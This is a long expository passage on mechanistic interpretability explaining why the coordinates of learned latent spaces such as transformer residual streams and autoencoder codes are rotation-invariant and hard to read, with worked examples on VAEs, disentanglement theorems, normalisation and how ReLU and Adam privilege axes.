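# Why the coordinates of a learned latent space are hard to interpret, and what dictionary learning recovers instead

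## What does it mean for one dimension of a latent space to be interpretable?

A neural network converts each input, such as an image or a passage of text, into lists of numbers, from which it computes its output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. An obvious first step is to take one number at a time and check which inputs make it large. This sometimes works, as with the units in some vision networks that detect curves. But it mostly fails in large language models, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In these models, a single number often rises for inputs that seem to have nothing in common. This is partly because many networks would work equally well with rotated axes, and partly because a network can represent more properties than it has axes. Dictionary learning methods look for a set of directions that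 is easier to interpret, usually with far more directions than axes, and describe each input with only a few of them.

### Activation vectors, axes and directions

A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds some constants, and applies a simple function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a small layer with inputs x and y might compute x + y and 2x + y, then apply ReLU to both. For the input (1, 2), it produces (3, 4). For (2, −3), the sums are −1 and 1, which ReLU changes to (0, 1).

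For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called an *activation vector*. Two numbers specify a point on graph paper, so (3, 4) is the point 3 units along and 4 units up. In the same way, the thousands of numbers produced by a layer in a language model specify a point in a space with thousands of axes, called a *latent space*. Each number is a *coordinate*, the point's value along one axis. Inputs with similar patterns of activation are close together in this space (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

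A *direction* is an arrow of length one from the origin. The axes are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) is another direction. The *dot product* measures how far a point lies along a direction, and is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For the point (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), it is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. For the same point and the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), it is 0. So the point has the coordinates (3, 4) on the original axes and (5, 0) on the tilted pair. Each pair is a *basis*, which means that every point in the plane is a weighted sum of the two directions in exactly one way.

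Suppose the layer processes film reviews, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) tracks how positive a review is while (−0.8, 0.6) tracks how formal it is. A review with positivity 4 and formality 3 sits at (0, 5). Its first coordinate is zero, as it would be for a review that scores 0 on both properties, so that coordinate alone can't distinguish the two reviews. But the dot product of a review's position with either direction recovers the corresponding property exactly.

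### Three latent spaces

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a list of numbers called the code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from the code. In a plain autoencoder the code is usually much shorter than the input, which forces the network to summarise the input. The designer chooses whether to apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each coordinate of the code. Many plain autoencoders use none, so the code is the direct output of a matrix multiplication, while the sparse autoencoders used in dictionary learning apply one to every coordinate.

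The other two spaces belong to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and this vector is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the model's components as reading from this stream and adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

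$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h'),$$

where the attention block moves information between tokens and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each token separately. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything that earlier blocks have added. No function acts on its coordinates one by one. In theory its axes have no special status, though *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that in practice this is not quite true.

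Inside the MLP block the situation is different. The block computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector into a much longer list, the function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and $W_2$ brings the result back to the original size. The entries just after $\sigma$ are the hidden *neurons*. Because $\sigma$ acts on each axis separately, the choice of axes affects the result. In the film-review example, applying ReLU along the original axes gives a different result from applying it along the tilted ones. Researchers call the axes along which $\sigma$ acts a *privileged basis*. These axes are privileged because of how the network computes, and they may not mean anything to a person.

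### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways for a network to represent things. In a *local* code, each thing has its own unit. In a *distributed* code, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Local codes are much easier to read but use units inefficiently. Ten on/off units can represent only ten things in a local code, even though they have 1,024 possible patterns.

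Hinton and colleagues cared more about the argument from generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. This changes the weights on connections from the units that are active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, the corrections change the connections from units shared by all apes, and the fact about onions becomes tied to the units that distinguish chimpanzees. In a local code, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections does not affect the gorilla unit, so generalising from one to the other requires an extra mechanism. The drawback of sharing units is that unrelated items interfere with one another.

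The individual units of a distributed code can still be interpretable. In the 1986 scheme, each active unit stands for a "microfeature" of the item, so "chimpanzee" may be spread over dozens of units, one of which means only "ape". Olah (2023) makes a related point in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note from Anthropic, using an example from the neuroscience literature. A network that has to distinguish red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares could use four units, one per object. It could also use one unit for colour and one for shape, which spreads every object over two units but still gives each unit a plain meaning. Olah calls this second code composition and distinguishes it from superposition, which packs more features into a space than it has dimensions.

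Reading individual coordinates therefore depends on the code being local for *properties*, with one coordinate for each property. The colour-and-shape network meets this condition, but the film-review layer does not, because positivity and formality are each spread over both coordinates.

### How researchers test a coordinate

*Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, defines an interpretable dimension as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Nobody can check that for every input, so researchers rely on several partial tests.

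The easiest way to check whether a coordinate is interpretable is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that drive the coordinate highest. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of image models, uses the term "concept coverage" for how consistently one recognisable concept appears among those top inputs. One unit in the study, number 511, fires very often on gull-like birds. But the top inputs are a small, extreme sample, so a coordinate could peak on gulls and still take middling values on many other things.

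Prediction is a more demanding test. A person or a language model writes a short description of what the coordinate fires on. Another person or model then sees only the description and predicts the coordinate's values on fresh inputs, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual values. This gives a number instead of a judgement, and it can cover ordinary inputs as well as extreme ones. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) points out that descriptions tend to include inputs on which the coordinate doesn't fire and leave out inputs on which it does. A good score can also mislead. If a coordinate fires on recipes and on legal citations, the description "recipes or legal citations" will predict its values very well, even though its top inputs share no single pattern.

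Neither test shows that the network uses the coordinate. To test this, researchers change the coordinate's value partway through a computation and observe the effect on the output. In an ideal case described by Barez and colleagues, a neuron activates strongly on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related ideas when someone turns its activation up or down.

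Real units often fall short of this ideal. Arad and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a longer list of mostly zeros, in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Each entry in the longer list is a *latent* and has its own direction in the original space. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes when passed directly to the model's output step. The *input score* is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. The *output score* measures how much amplifying the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience," promotes the list's best-placed token. They sampled 100 latents from every layer, 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger. Few scored high on both measures.

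One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is practically zero. Amplifying it moderately did not make the model write "primary", and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 shows the reverse pattern, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was amplified, the model continued "She saw" with a fluent line about a girl whose hair was a mess.

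The "primary" case is good evidence that recognisable inputs do not guarantee a matching effect. The "hair" case is weaker evidence that a recognisable effect does not guarantee recognisable inputs. The input score compares the tokens that activate a latent with the tokens it promotes, so a latent that fired reliably on the adjectives *before* "hair" would score zero even though its inputs were regular.

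A unit can also matter a great deal without having the same effect each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which each prompt assigns labels to groups of arbitrary trigger words, and the model must give the right label when one group reappears. In one autoencoder, nine latents were active on almost all such prompts. Zeroing them cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas zeroing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. When latents of this kind were removed one at a time, the pattern of changes in the scores of all possible next tokens mostly differed from prompt to prompt. The correct label also differs between prompts, so a latent that helps to look it up should favour a different word each time. Such a latent fails the intervention test if we expect one particular word to become likelier,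 but passes if we expect the lookup to break.

### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, but it is hard to define the term more exactly. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that people understand, but that would exclude a chemical pattern that a protein-folding model discovered before people did. They leaned towards properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

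Most work on dictionary learning also assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction, which is usually called the *linear representation hypothesis*. If two features have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ and are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$. Only the map from strengths to activation vector has to be linear, so the features can be complicated functions of the input.

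In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that arithmetic works on word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen", as if one direction represented gender. Others found similar arithmetic in image generators, and also found single neurons that track one recognisable property. Such neurons are directions that happen to lie along an axis. Later studies fitted *linear probes*, which predict a property from a weighted sum of the coordinates, and recovered facts such as the latitude and longitude of places from language models. There is also a theoretical reason to expect features to be represented as directions. A layer begins by taking dot products, so a neuron can detect a linearly represented feature in a single step, while other formats would generally take several layers to decode.

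Evidence for linear representations is less consistent than the famous examples suggest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Relations that are common in training text, such as country and capital, tend to be linear, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, tend not to be. Some apparent failures come from looking for the wrong property. In a network that had learned to play Othello, probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

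Other cases look like real exceptions. Days of the week lie on a circle in some language models, and one recurrent network stored the positions of tokens in nested shells. These cases count against the strong claim that *all* features are directions. No counterexample can refute the weak claim that *some* are, which makes it a poor hypothesis. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that each claim should name a model, a place inside it, a feature and a dataset. It should also say whether the feature can merely be decoded there, which is all a probe can support, or whether the network also uses it.

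Even the meaning of "linear" is unsettled. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes two meanings, either that each feature has its own one-dimensional direction or that features add and scale like vectors. It also shows that a network can produce circles by compressing one-dimensional features, so finding the months arranged in a circle does not necessarily refute the first meaning.

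The working assumption that features are directions is still useful, because it turns a vague question about meaning into one about geometry. A coordinate is easy to interpret when one feature's direction lies along its axis and the other features' directions have little or no component along that axis. Neither axis in the film-review layer meets this condition, even though both features are directions and can be fully recovered.

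## Why can the axes be rotated without changing what the model does?

The film-review layer stores positivity along (0.6, 0.8) and formality along (−0.8, 0.6). A second network could give the same answers while storing positivity along the first axis and formality along the second. An engineer could build it by rotating every activation vector in the layer and applying the same rotation to the weights that read those vectors.

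Turning a vector means multiplying it by an *orthogonal* matrix $Q$, one for which $Q^\top Q = I$. Here $Q^\top$ is the transpose of $Q$ (its rows written as columns), and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. So $Q^\top$ undoes $Q$. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths and dot products. They include mirror images as well as turns, but researchers usually call all of them rotations. For the film reviews, the matrix is

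$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotation moves a review with positivity 4 and formality 3 from (0, 5) to (4, 3), so each coordinate now gives one property. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has weights (1, 2). On the original vector it computes 1 × 0 + 2 × 5 = 10. Rotating the weights the same way gives (2.2, 0.4), and on the rotated vector the neuron computes 2.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 10. The same holds for every review and every neuron, because $(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w \cdot h$ for any rotation $Q$, so the two networks produce identical outputs.

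### Rotating the code of an autoencoder

In an autoencoder with no nonlinear functions, the encoder is a matrix $E$ and the decoder is a matrix $D$. The code for an input $x$ is $Ex$, and the reconstruction is $DEx$. Now insert a rotation after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder:

$$(DQ^\top)(QE)x = D(Q^\top Q)Ex = DEx.$$

The new encoder $QE$ and the new decoder $DQ^\top$ have the same shapes as the old ones, so they form another autoencoder of the same kind, and it gives the same output as the original for every possible input. The rest of the encoder and decoder can be arbitrarily deep and nonlinear, as long as the encoder's last step and the decoder's first step are matrix multiplications. The argument fails if a ReLU acts on the code, because the result of a ReLU depends on the choice of axes.

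A linear autoencoder trained on squared error can be solved by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) point out in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that this is one of infinitely many solutions. Rotating the code, or even stretching it, leaves the error at its minimum as long as the decoder reverses the change. The training objective determines which subspace the code describes, but not the axes within it.

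They illustrate the cost to interpretability with images of faces. Suppose an ideal code has three coordinates: $a$ for azimuth (how far the face is turned to the side), $s$ for skin brightness and $h$ for hair length. A rotation in three dimensions replaces them with three new coordinates:

$$\begin{aligned} z_1 &= 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h, \\ z_2 &= 0.25a + 0.75s - 0.61h, \\ z_3 &= -0.61a + 0.61s + 0.50h. \end{aligned}$$

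The decoder can undo the rotation exactly, so the reconstructions are as good as before. But if $z_1$ is 0.75, the face could be turned by one unit, with average skin and hair, or it could look straight ahead, with either skin three units brighter than average or hair about 1.2 units longer. Lengthening the hair by one unit and changing nothing else moves all three coordinates, by 0.61, −0.61 and 0.50. Anyone who knows the rotation can still compute the azimuth as $0.75z_1 + 0.25z_2 - 0.61z_3$, but no single coordinate gives it.

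### What one coordinate holds in a large space

In this three-dimensional example, $z_1$ still partly reflects azimuth after the rotation. If the three facial properties vary independently and by equal amounts, azimuth accounts for about 56% of the variance of $z_1$, hair length for 38% and skin brightness for 6%. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a rotated coordinate would keep almost none of its original meaning.

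To see why, take a random direction $u$ of length one in $d$ dimensions. The squares of its coordinates add up to 1. No axis differs from any other, so each square must average $1/d$:

$$u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_d^2 = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{average of } u_i^2 = \frac{1}{d} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{typical size of } u_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* uses this estimate for features in a language model whose residual stream has 1,280 dimensions. A feature of strength 1 in a random direction would put about 0.028 on each coordinate, and even the largest coordinate would typically be only about 0.1.

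Every other active feature also contributes a little to each coordinate. If 50 features of equal strength are active and their directions are random, each accounts for about 2% of a coordinate's expected square. The coordinate then looks like noise, but the dot product with $u$ still picks up the feature at full strength because it adds 1,280 tiny contributions of the same sign.

### Rotating the residual stream

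A transformer has many more parts than an autoencoder, but the same trick works because every part reads from the residual stream through a matrix and writes to it through a matrix. For the MLP block, replace the stream vector $h$ with $Qh$, the reading matrix $W_1$ with $W_1Q^\top$, the writing matrix $W_2$ with $QW_2$, and the output constants $b_2$ with $Qb_2$. The block then computes

$$QW_2\,\sigma(W_1Q^\top Qh + b_1) + Qb_2 = Q\,\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1h + b_1) + b_2\big) = Q\,\mathrm{MLP}(h).$$

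The rotation cancels before the vector reaches the nonlinear function $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ receives the same numbers as before. The writing matrix then reapplies the rotation. Adding the result to the stream gives $Qh + Q\,\mathrm{MLP}(h) = Q(h + \mathrm{MLP}(h))$, which is the original model's stream vector after the same step, rotated by $Q$.

Attention works the same way. It reads the stream through three matrices, which produce the queries, keys and values. When these matrices absorb $Q^\top$, the queries, keys and values stay the same, and so do the dot products of queries and keys, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The block's output matrix absorbs $Q$, as does the embedding matrix, which gives each token its first vector at the start of the model. At the end, the matrix that turns the stream into scores for the next token absorbs $Q^\top$, so the scores are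 unchanged.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that the axes can be rotated throughout the network without changing what the model does, and called this *computational invariance*. All the layers normally have to share one rotation, because each block adds its output to the output of earlier blocks. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) explain in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* that using a different rotation for each layer requires an extra matrix on the path between layers to convert from one set of axes to the next.

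The rotation symmetry does not extend to the neurons inside the MLP block, because their axes form a privileged basis. In general, reordering the neurons is the only change to these axes that leaves the model's behavior the same.

Engineers already rely on this invariance. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated models so that the axes lined up with the principal components of the stream, then deleted the axes along which the stream varied least. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and kept 99% of its performance on a set of tasks. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, so the deletion caused all the lost performance. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance to run language models with 4-bit numbers.

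*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) describes a privacy scheme in which a user turns text into embeddings, multiplies them by a secret rotation and sends them to a server, which runs a model with correspondingly rotated weights. Without the rotation, an attacker could compare the vectors the server receives with the public table of token embeddings, and the true token was among the ten best guesses more than 35% of the time. With the rotation, that figure fell to 1.3% or less, even when the attacker tried to work out the rotation from the weights. The rotation doesn't change the lengths of the vectors, the distances between them or the attention scores, so the server can still see these. The model uses the relations between vectors, which stay the same even though the individual coordinates depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

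### The small exception made by normalisation

The derivation so far leaves out one step. Before a block reads from the stream, transformers rescale the vector to a standard size. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length. With a single adjustable scale $\gamma$, it computes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

A rotation doesn't change the length $\lVert h \rVert$, so normalising $Qh$ gives exactly the same result as normalising $h$ and then rotating. This still holds when practical versions add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. In a transformer without normalisation, any invertible matrix could take the place of $Q$, including one that stretches some directions and squashes others. With RMSNorm, only matrices that preserve length work, because RMSNorm depends on length.

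Most real models scale each coordinate separately, and this scaling does not commute with a rotation. The axes can still be rotated because the scaled vector goes directly into a reading matrix. Scaling followed by a matrix multiplication is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, so an engineer can fold the scales into the reading matrix first and then rotate.

The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate. The average is proportional to the dot product of $h$ with the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$, so subtracting it removes the part of $h$ that lies along $\mathbf{1}$. This step depends on the axes because it treats one direction differently from the rest, but it is also multiplication by a matrix, $M = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. Ashkboos and colleagues fold $M$ into every matrix that writes to the stream, so the vectors arrive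 with their average already removed. LayerNorm then only has to divide by length, and the model's outputs don't change. Every LayerNorm transformer therefore has an equivalent version whose stream allows all rotations. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same rewriting.

Even without the rewriting, the exception is small. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) shows that the matrices that commute with both the subtraction and the rescaling are the orthogonal matrices whose rows and columns all have the same sum. Such a matrix keeps the all-ones direction in place or reverses it, and can rotate the other $d-1$ dimensions freely. In three dimensions, it can be any rotation about the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1). A quarter turn about that line takes the first axis, (1, 0, 0), to roughly (0.33, 0.91, −0.24), which mixes all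 three coordinates.

The special direction also seems to matter little in practice. According to *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024), the vectors in GPT-J and Pythia models, which use LayerNorm, are nearly perpendicular to the all-ones direction before the subtraction. So are the vectors in Llama 3 8B, which has no subtraction step.

### Variational autoencoders

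A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) encodes each input as a probability distribution over codes, called the *posterior*. The encoder outputs the centre and spread of this distribution, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the input from a code drawn at random from it. Training also pushes each posterior towards a fixed distribution called the *prior*. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, which is unchanged by rotation around the origin.

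Ideally, training would maximise the *log-likelihood*, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data. This is too hard to compute, so training maximises a lower bound on it, the ELBO. Rolínek and colleagues state that, for any encoder and decoder with a rotationally symmetric prior, rotating the encoder's output by a matrix $U$ and having the decoder undo the rotation changes neither the log-likelihood nor the ELBO.

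The proof of the first takes one line. The probability of an input $x$ is an average over all codes, so for the rotated model

$$\int p(z)\,p(x \mid U^\top z)\,dz = \int p(Uz)\,p(x \mid z)\,dz = \int p(z)\,p(x \mid z)\,dz.$$

The first step relabels the codes, which is allowed because rotations preserve volume. The second uses the symmetry of the prior, $p(Uz) = p(z)$. The ELBO is also unchanged, because the gap between it and the log-likelihood stays the same. This gap measures how far the encoder's distribution over codes is from the true posterior, and both distributions rotate together.

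These propositions make it puzzling that VAEs often learn coordinates with recognisable meanings. In the β-VAE, a variant with an adjustable weight on staying close to the prior, a single coordinate learned from photographs of celebrities controlled how far the face turned left or right and little else. If every rotation scores equally well, something other than the score must have selected this one.

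Rolínek and colleagues trace the effect to a shortcut in how people implement VAEs. The encoder outputs one variance per coordinate and no correlations between coordinates, so each cloud is an ellipse whose long and short sides lie along the axes (a *diagonal posterior*). Rotating such an ellipse usually tilts it, and the encoder can't represent a tilted ellipse. The propositions compare a VAE with its rotated copy, but under this restriction training usually couldn't produce that copy.

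A small example shows why some orientations then do better than others. Suppose the decoder turns a code $(x, y)$ into the three numbers $4x + y$, $-3x + y$ and $5x - y$. Random noise in the code causes errors in the output. If the noise has variance $\sigma_x^2$ on the first coordinate and $\sigma_y^2$ on the second, the expected squared error is

$$(4^2 + 3^2 + 5^2)\,\sigma_x^2 + (1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2)\,\sigma_y^2 = 50\sigma_x^2 + 3\sigma_y^2.$$

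The network can't simply remove the noise, because less noise means a greater departure from the prior. To a good approximation, the size of that departure fixes the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$. If the product is 1, the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{50 \times 3} \approx 24.5$, which the network reaches by coding $x$ precisely and leaving $y$ noisy. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the weights from 50 and 3 to 30.5 and 22.5, so both coordinates matter about equally, and the smallest possible error rises to 52.4. The best orientation is about 5 degrees from the original and gives an error of 23.2. At that orientation, the decoder's responses to the two coordinates are exactly perpendicular.

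For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues prove a local version of this result. It applies to a simplified form of the loss, in which each coordinate is either precise or so noisy that the decoder ignores it. At every minimum of this loss, small changes to different coordinates of the code cause perpendicular changes in the output.

Their experiments support the explanation. They scored how well each coordinate isolated one underlying factor, on a scale from 0 to 1. On artificial data generated from two factors by a linear map, the β-VAE scored 0.99. An otherwise similar model whose encoder could describe tilted ellipses scored 0.71, the same as a plain autoencoder. On images of simple shapes, the three models scored 0.33, 0.12 and 0.09, respectively.

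However, the diagonal posterior finds directions of unequal variance, which need not match the properties people care about. When the two artificial factors varied equally, the β-VAE's axes had a different angle in each run, and its average score was only 0.51. Stretching one factor by half brought the score back to 0.98.

### An impossibility theorem that goes beyond rotations

The propositions on VAEs depend on a round prior, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that using a prior with corners is not enough to solve the problem. This holds even though, for example, most rotations of an evenly filled square move its corners outside the original square. In a *disentangled* representation, changing a single underlying factor changes a single coordinate.

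Their theorem concerns random factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, with $d > 1$, whose joint density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. In other words, the factors are independent. The *support* of $z$ is the region in which it can fall. Under these assumptions, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ from the support onto itself with two properties:

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u, \qquad P(f(z) \le u) = P(z \le u) \ \text{ for all } u \text{ in the support}.$$

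The condition on the derivatives means that every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every factor. The condition on the probabilities means that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$.

The proof builds $f$ by stretching each coordinate separately until the distribution becomes a standard Gaussian, applying a rotation matrix with no zero entries, and then reversing the stretching. For example, with two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a rotation of 45 degrees, the point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is. The point (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0, 1.28) on the Gaussian scale, rotates to (−0.91, 0.91), and returns to the square as (0.18, 0.82). The two starting points differ only in the second factor, but the results differ in both coordinates. The transformed points still fill the square evenly.

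$f$ and its inverse can be inserted into a model just as $Q$ and $Q^\top$ can be inserted into an autoencoder. Suppose a decoder produces images from $z$. A second decoder could take $f(z)$, apply $f^{-1}$ and then do what the first one does. Both models produce images with exactly the same distribution, so a method that learns only from unlabelled images cannot distinguish between the two models. If the method's code is disentangled with respect to one model's factors, it is entangled with respect to the other's.

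The theorem therefore covers many priors that are not rotationally symmetric, and mixing functions that bend the space as well as rotate it. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result when the factors are dependent, but they don't prove one. They stress that the theorem applies to *arbitrary* models. The second decoder must undo $f$, which a restricted decoder may not be able to do. For instance, Comon (1994) showed that independent, non-Gaussian factors can be recovered if the decoder must be linear. Dictionary learning restricts the model in a different way, by requiring sparsity.

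Learning disentangled factors without labels thus requires assumptions about the model, and data that happen to fit them. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) showed in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that VAEs had benefited from both. The diagonal posterior is the assumption, and in two standard test datasets the directions of greatest local variance happen to match the factors the datasets' designers chose. Zietlow and colleagues altered each image slightly, so that the factors stayed intact but the directions of greatest local variance no longer matched them. The VAEs' scores dropped sharply, while a method based on a different principle did as well as before.

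### What the argument needs, and what follows

The model has rotated copies that are equally good, but their existence doesn't determine which copy training will produce. Determining that requires four premises, each of which can be false.

| Premise | Holds for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|
| **Function class:** each rotated copy is also a network of the permitted kind, with the same outputs | Linear autoencoder codes; the residual stream, once the normalisation is rewritten | Neurons just after a ReLU; VAEs with a diagonal posterior |
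| **Loss:** each rotated copy has the same loss | Any loss on the outputs, with or without a penalty on squared weights | A penalty on the absolute values of the weights |
| **Optimiser:** training a rotated copy gives the rotated result | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Adam |
| **Initialisation:** each rotated copy is an equally likely starting point | Independent Gaussian weights with equal variance within each matrix | Independent uniform weights |

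For the optimiser, write all the network's weights as one long list $\theta$, and let $R\theta$ be the weights of the rotated copy. $R$ is itself a rotation of this longer list. The two copies have the same loss, $L(R\theta) = L(\theta)$, and it follows that their gradients are related by $\nabla L(R\theta) = R\,\nabla L(\theta)$. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on the rotated copy then gives

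$$R\theta - \eta\,\nabla L(R\theta) = R\,\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\big),$$

which is the original network's next step, rotated. The same is true of every later step, so two runs that start as rotated copies and see the same data end as rotated copies. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, give the same argument for rotations of a network's input. They imagine two people who fit one regression by gradient descent, one of whom sees everything in rotated axes. Both arrive at the same solution, each in their own axes.

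Rotation also leaves the distribution of the initial weights unchanged if they are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance. Their joint probability density depends only on the sum of their squares, which a rotation preserves. Other distributions generally change under rotation. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) makes the same distinction for rotations of the input, where drawing weights independently from an arbitrary distribution guarantees only that the axes are interchangeable.

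The first two premises imply only that for every network whose features lie along the axes, there are infinitely many networks whose features do not, but which have the same outputs and loss. All four premises together imply that training is equally likely to produce any rotated copy, so any given feature is equally likely to point in any direction. In 1,280 dimensions, the chance that a random direction has a coordinate larger than 0.5 on any axis is less than one in $10^{70}$.

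Few real training runs meet all four premises exactly. Most developers of language models use Adam or a close variant, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) and *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) both prove that rotating the starting point does not simply rotate Adam's results. Once a premise fails, alignment is no longer wildly improbable. But the failure doesn't show that features line up with the axes, or that a person could interpret the axes if something did. The symmetry therefore gives no reason to expect meaningful coordinates in a real residual stream, but it cannot prove that there are none.

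## When do individual axes carry meaning after all?

In many trained networks, the axes differ from other directions because nonlinear functions such as ReLU act on one coordinate at a time and because the optimizer Adam adjusts each weight separately. Researchers have mostly studied the effect of nonlinear functions in image networks and the effect of Adam in the residual streams of language models.

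### What an elementwise nonlinearity changes

With the vector (1, −2) and the rotation $Q$ from the film-review example, the result depends on whether ReLU or the rotation comes first. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which $Q$ rotates to (0.6, −0.8). Rotating first gives (−1, −2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0).

In a linear autoencoder, the next matrix could absorb the rotation $Q$. With a ReLU, that would require a matrix $B$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(Qh) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for every $h$. But ReLU turns both (1, −2) and (1, 0) into (1, 0), so $B$ would have to give the same result for both. Rotating them before applying ReLU gives (0, 0) for the first and (0.6, 0) for the second, so no such matrix exists.

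Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of axes a later matrix *can* absorb. For a nonlinear function $\sigma$, these are the invertible matrices $A$ for which some invertible $B$ satisfies

$$\sigma(Ah) = B\,\sigma(h) \quad \text{for all } h.$$

For ReLU, $A$ can only reorder the coordinates and multiply each by a positive number. Doubling a neuron's input doubles its output, and the next layer can cancel this by halving a weight. GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, allow only reordering, according to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Godfrey and colleagues also proved a converse for ReLU. If every matrix it allows maps the same finite set of rays from the origin onto itself, then each of those rays lies along an axis, so the symmetry of a ReLU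 layer is enough to identify its axes.

They tested the theory on a small image classifier. They transformed the input to one ReLU layer, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers. Accuracy fell much less after a random reordering and rescaling of the coordinates than after a random rotation.

A rotation *after* the ReLU doesn't change the function the network computes if the next step is a matrix multiplication, because the matrix can be adjusted to undo it. The new coordinates, however, are mixtures of neurons. Researchers can therefore test whether the neurons' own axes are easier to interpret than other directions in the same network.

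### The dispute over image networks

Early studies of image networks often judged units only by the images that activated them most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned this practice in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a layer that turns an image $x$ into an activation vector $\phi(x)$, they looked for the images with the largest dot product $\phi(x) \cdot v$, first with $v$ along an axis and then with $v$ in a random direction.

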